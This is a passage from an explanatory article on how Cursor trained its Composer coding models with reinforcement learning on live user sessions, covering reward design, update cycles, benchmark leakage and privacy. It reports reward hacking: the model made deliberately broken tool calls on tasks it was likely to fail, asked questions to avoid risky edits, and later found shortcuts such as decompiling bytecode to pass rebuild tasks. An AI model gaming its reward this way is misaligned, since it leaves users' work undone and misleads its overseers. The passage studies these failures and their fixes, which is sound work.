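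The measures may also be close to what the reward encourages. If so, the tests show that training changed users' reactions as intended, which is weaker evidence that the code improved, because a developer may keep an edit that contains a hidden bug. Composer 1.5 was also about to be superseded. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) gives 19 March as the planned launch date for Composer 2, a week before Cursor published these results.

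### Broken tool calls that hid failures

Reinforcement learning can raise a reward without producing the behaviour its designers wanted, a problem known as reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. That may have seemed a harmless way to clean the data, but it gave the model a way to avoid bad rewards. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then earns

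0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average. A discarded example has no effect on training, just like a reward of 0. Each failed attempt makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, which leaves more probability for broken calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is the better choice again. The article doesn't explain how the team noticed the problem. Average rewards would have been misleading, because discarding examples that were disproportionately likely to fail would have made the remaining data look better.

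Leaving cases out of training, as Meituan does when its inspection software breaks down, is safe only if the agent's behaviour doesn't affect which cases are left out.

### Questions that replaced risky edits

In the other case, part of the reward depended on edits. A bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

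Some of these questions were useful, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But however many questions the model asked, the reward never began to favour editing again. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of interactions with edits would have dropped steeply without a change to the reward. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't publish the new version. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question −0.2, editing becomes the better choice once it has more than a 40% chance of success.

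Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion, and this works as intended because a developer who is typing loses little without one. A developer who has asked Composer for a change, however, is waiting for it.

This fault could have improved the usual quality measures, because users keep a larger share of an agent's edits if it edits only when it is almost certain to be right. To notice the fault, a team would have to track how often the agent edits as well as how often users keep the edits. Meituan's preference training similarly produced a low bad-case rate by making the model avoid decisions.

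### What real users add

Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these reproduce the computer well but are much worse at reproducing the person who directs the agent. A simulated environment can run a command and return the real result, but a model playing the user has to predict what a developer wants, when they will lose patience and which of their team's unwritten habits matter. Training on live sessions uses real developers' reactions, so it doesn't depend on these predictions.

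This is an advantage over simulated customers like Meituan's, but live traffic has no known right answer. If the refund customer accepted the polite refusal and left, a reward based on reactions could count the run as a success.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain if their work doesn't get done. Developers can then treat each attempt as a bug report for the training system.

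Composer 2.5, a later version, gives some support to the point about simulations. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one kind of training task required the model to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a codebase, with tests to check the result. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with agent-based monitoring tools.

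The argument about complaints is less convincing for the two live cases. Users could object to a broken tool call, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their objections didn't affect training. Engineers found the excess of questions through monitoring. Real users can expose a flaw only if their reactions affect the reward or someone reviews them separately.

### What a reward for the whole run leaves out

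An engineer can see from a low reward that a session went badly, but not whether the model, the prompt or a tool was at fault. Without an attribution stage like Meituan's, Cursor could end up training Composer to avoid a faulty search tool that an engineer should have repaired.

Training on whole-run rewards also becomes less precise as runs get longer. Cursor notes that a single run in Composer's training can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the final reward is a noisy guide to where something went wrong. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and carries on with valid calls. One mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so training does little to correct it.

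For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback on individual turns, using self-distillation much like Meituan's. The teacher receives a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and the student learns from the teacher for that turn only. Cursor also continues to train on the reward for the whole run.

This again requires finding the faulty step. A missing tool is easy to find because it causes an error message. The refund agent's choice of order causes none, and Cursor doesn't explain how it finds such mistakes.

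Cursor also doesn't report how much the feedback on single turns contributed. In Cursor's CursorBench 3.1 results, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at an average cost of $0.55 per task, close to Claude Opus 4.7's best score of 64.8% at $11.02 per task. But Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on harder tasks, and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so its score reflects several changes.

### When a task lasts for hours

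In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work instead of a single edit. They were still adapting the training cycle to this.

If a task takes longer than Cursor's five-hour update cycle, the user's feedback will be about an outdated model. With an eight-hour task, for example, Cursor will have deployed at least one newer version before the user reacts. Cursor could wait longer between updates, which would slow the training, or accept data that is partly off-policy. Longer tasks would also give Cursor fewer rewards to average, and each reward would cover many more decisions.

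Cursor's later models have moved further towards such tasks. Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, and weighted its reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. The partnership's first model was Grok 4.5 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Its training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers and agents work, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

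That data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of the model's published results and removed the code from the data for future models. A similar leak could weaken the regression tests in the five-hour cycle, because a model trained on leaked code can score well on CursorBench even if it has become worse at other work.

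SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and by the end of November the product had been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether Cursor still uses it.

### Consent and stored sessions

Cursor trains only on sessions outside Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may store users' code, prompts and editor actions and train models on them when this setting is off. Even when it is on, model providers may still check prompts for abuse and store flagged conversations.

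According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. Individual users choose for themselves. The people whose reactions train the model may therefore include too few developers from large companies to represent Cursor's users as a whole. Live training removes the errors of a simulated user but can introduce this bias. Jackson and colleagues mention a plan to adapt Composer to particular organisations, but Privacy Mode limits it because an organisation would have to let Cursor train on its sessions.

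Allowing Cursor to train on their sessions can also expose users to data theft. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, describes how an attacker copied agent traces that the company had stored for a supplier, Fireworks. The attacker used an access key that Fireworks had exposed. The traces came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had Privacy Mode off. A few contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools.

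Most of the stolen traces dated from 2025, and Cursor had kept them for offline analysis. Sessions that old are of little use for on-policy training, which requires reactions to the current version. A company that trains this way could delete the full sessions soon after each cycle, but its engineers would then be unable to examine them when a user reported a fault weeks later.
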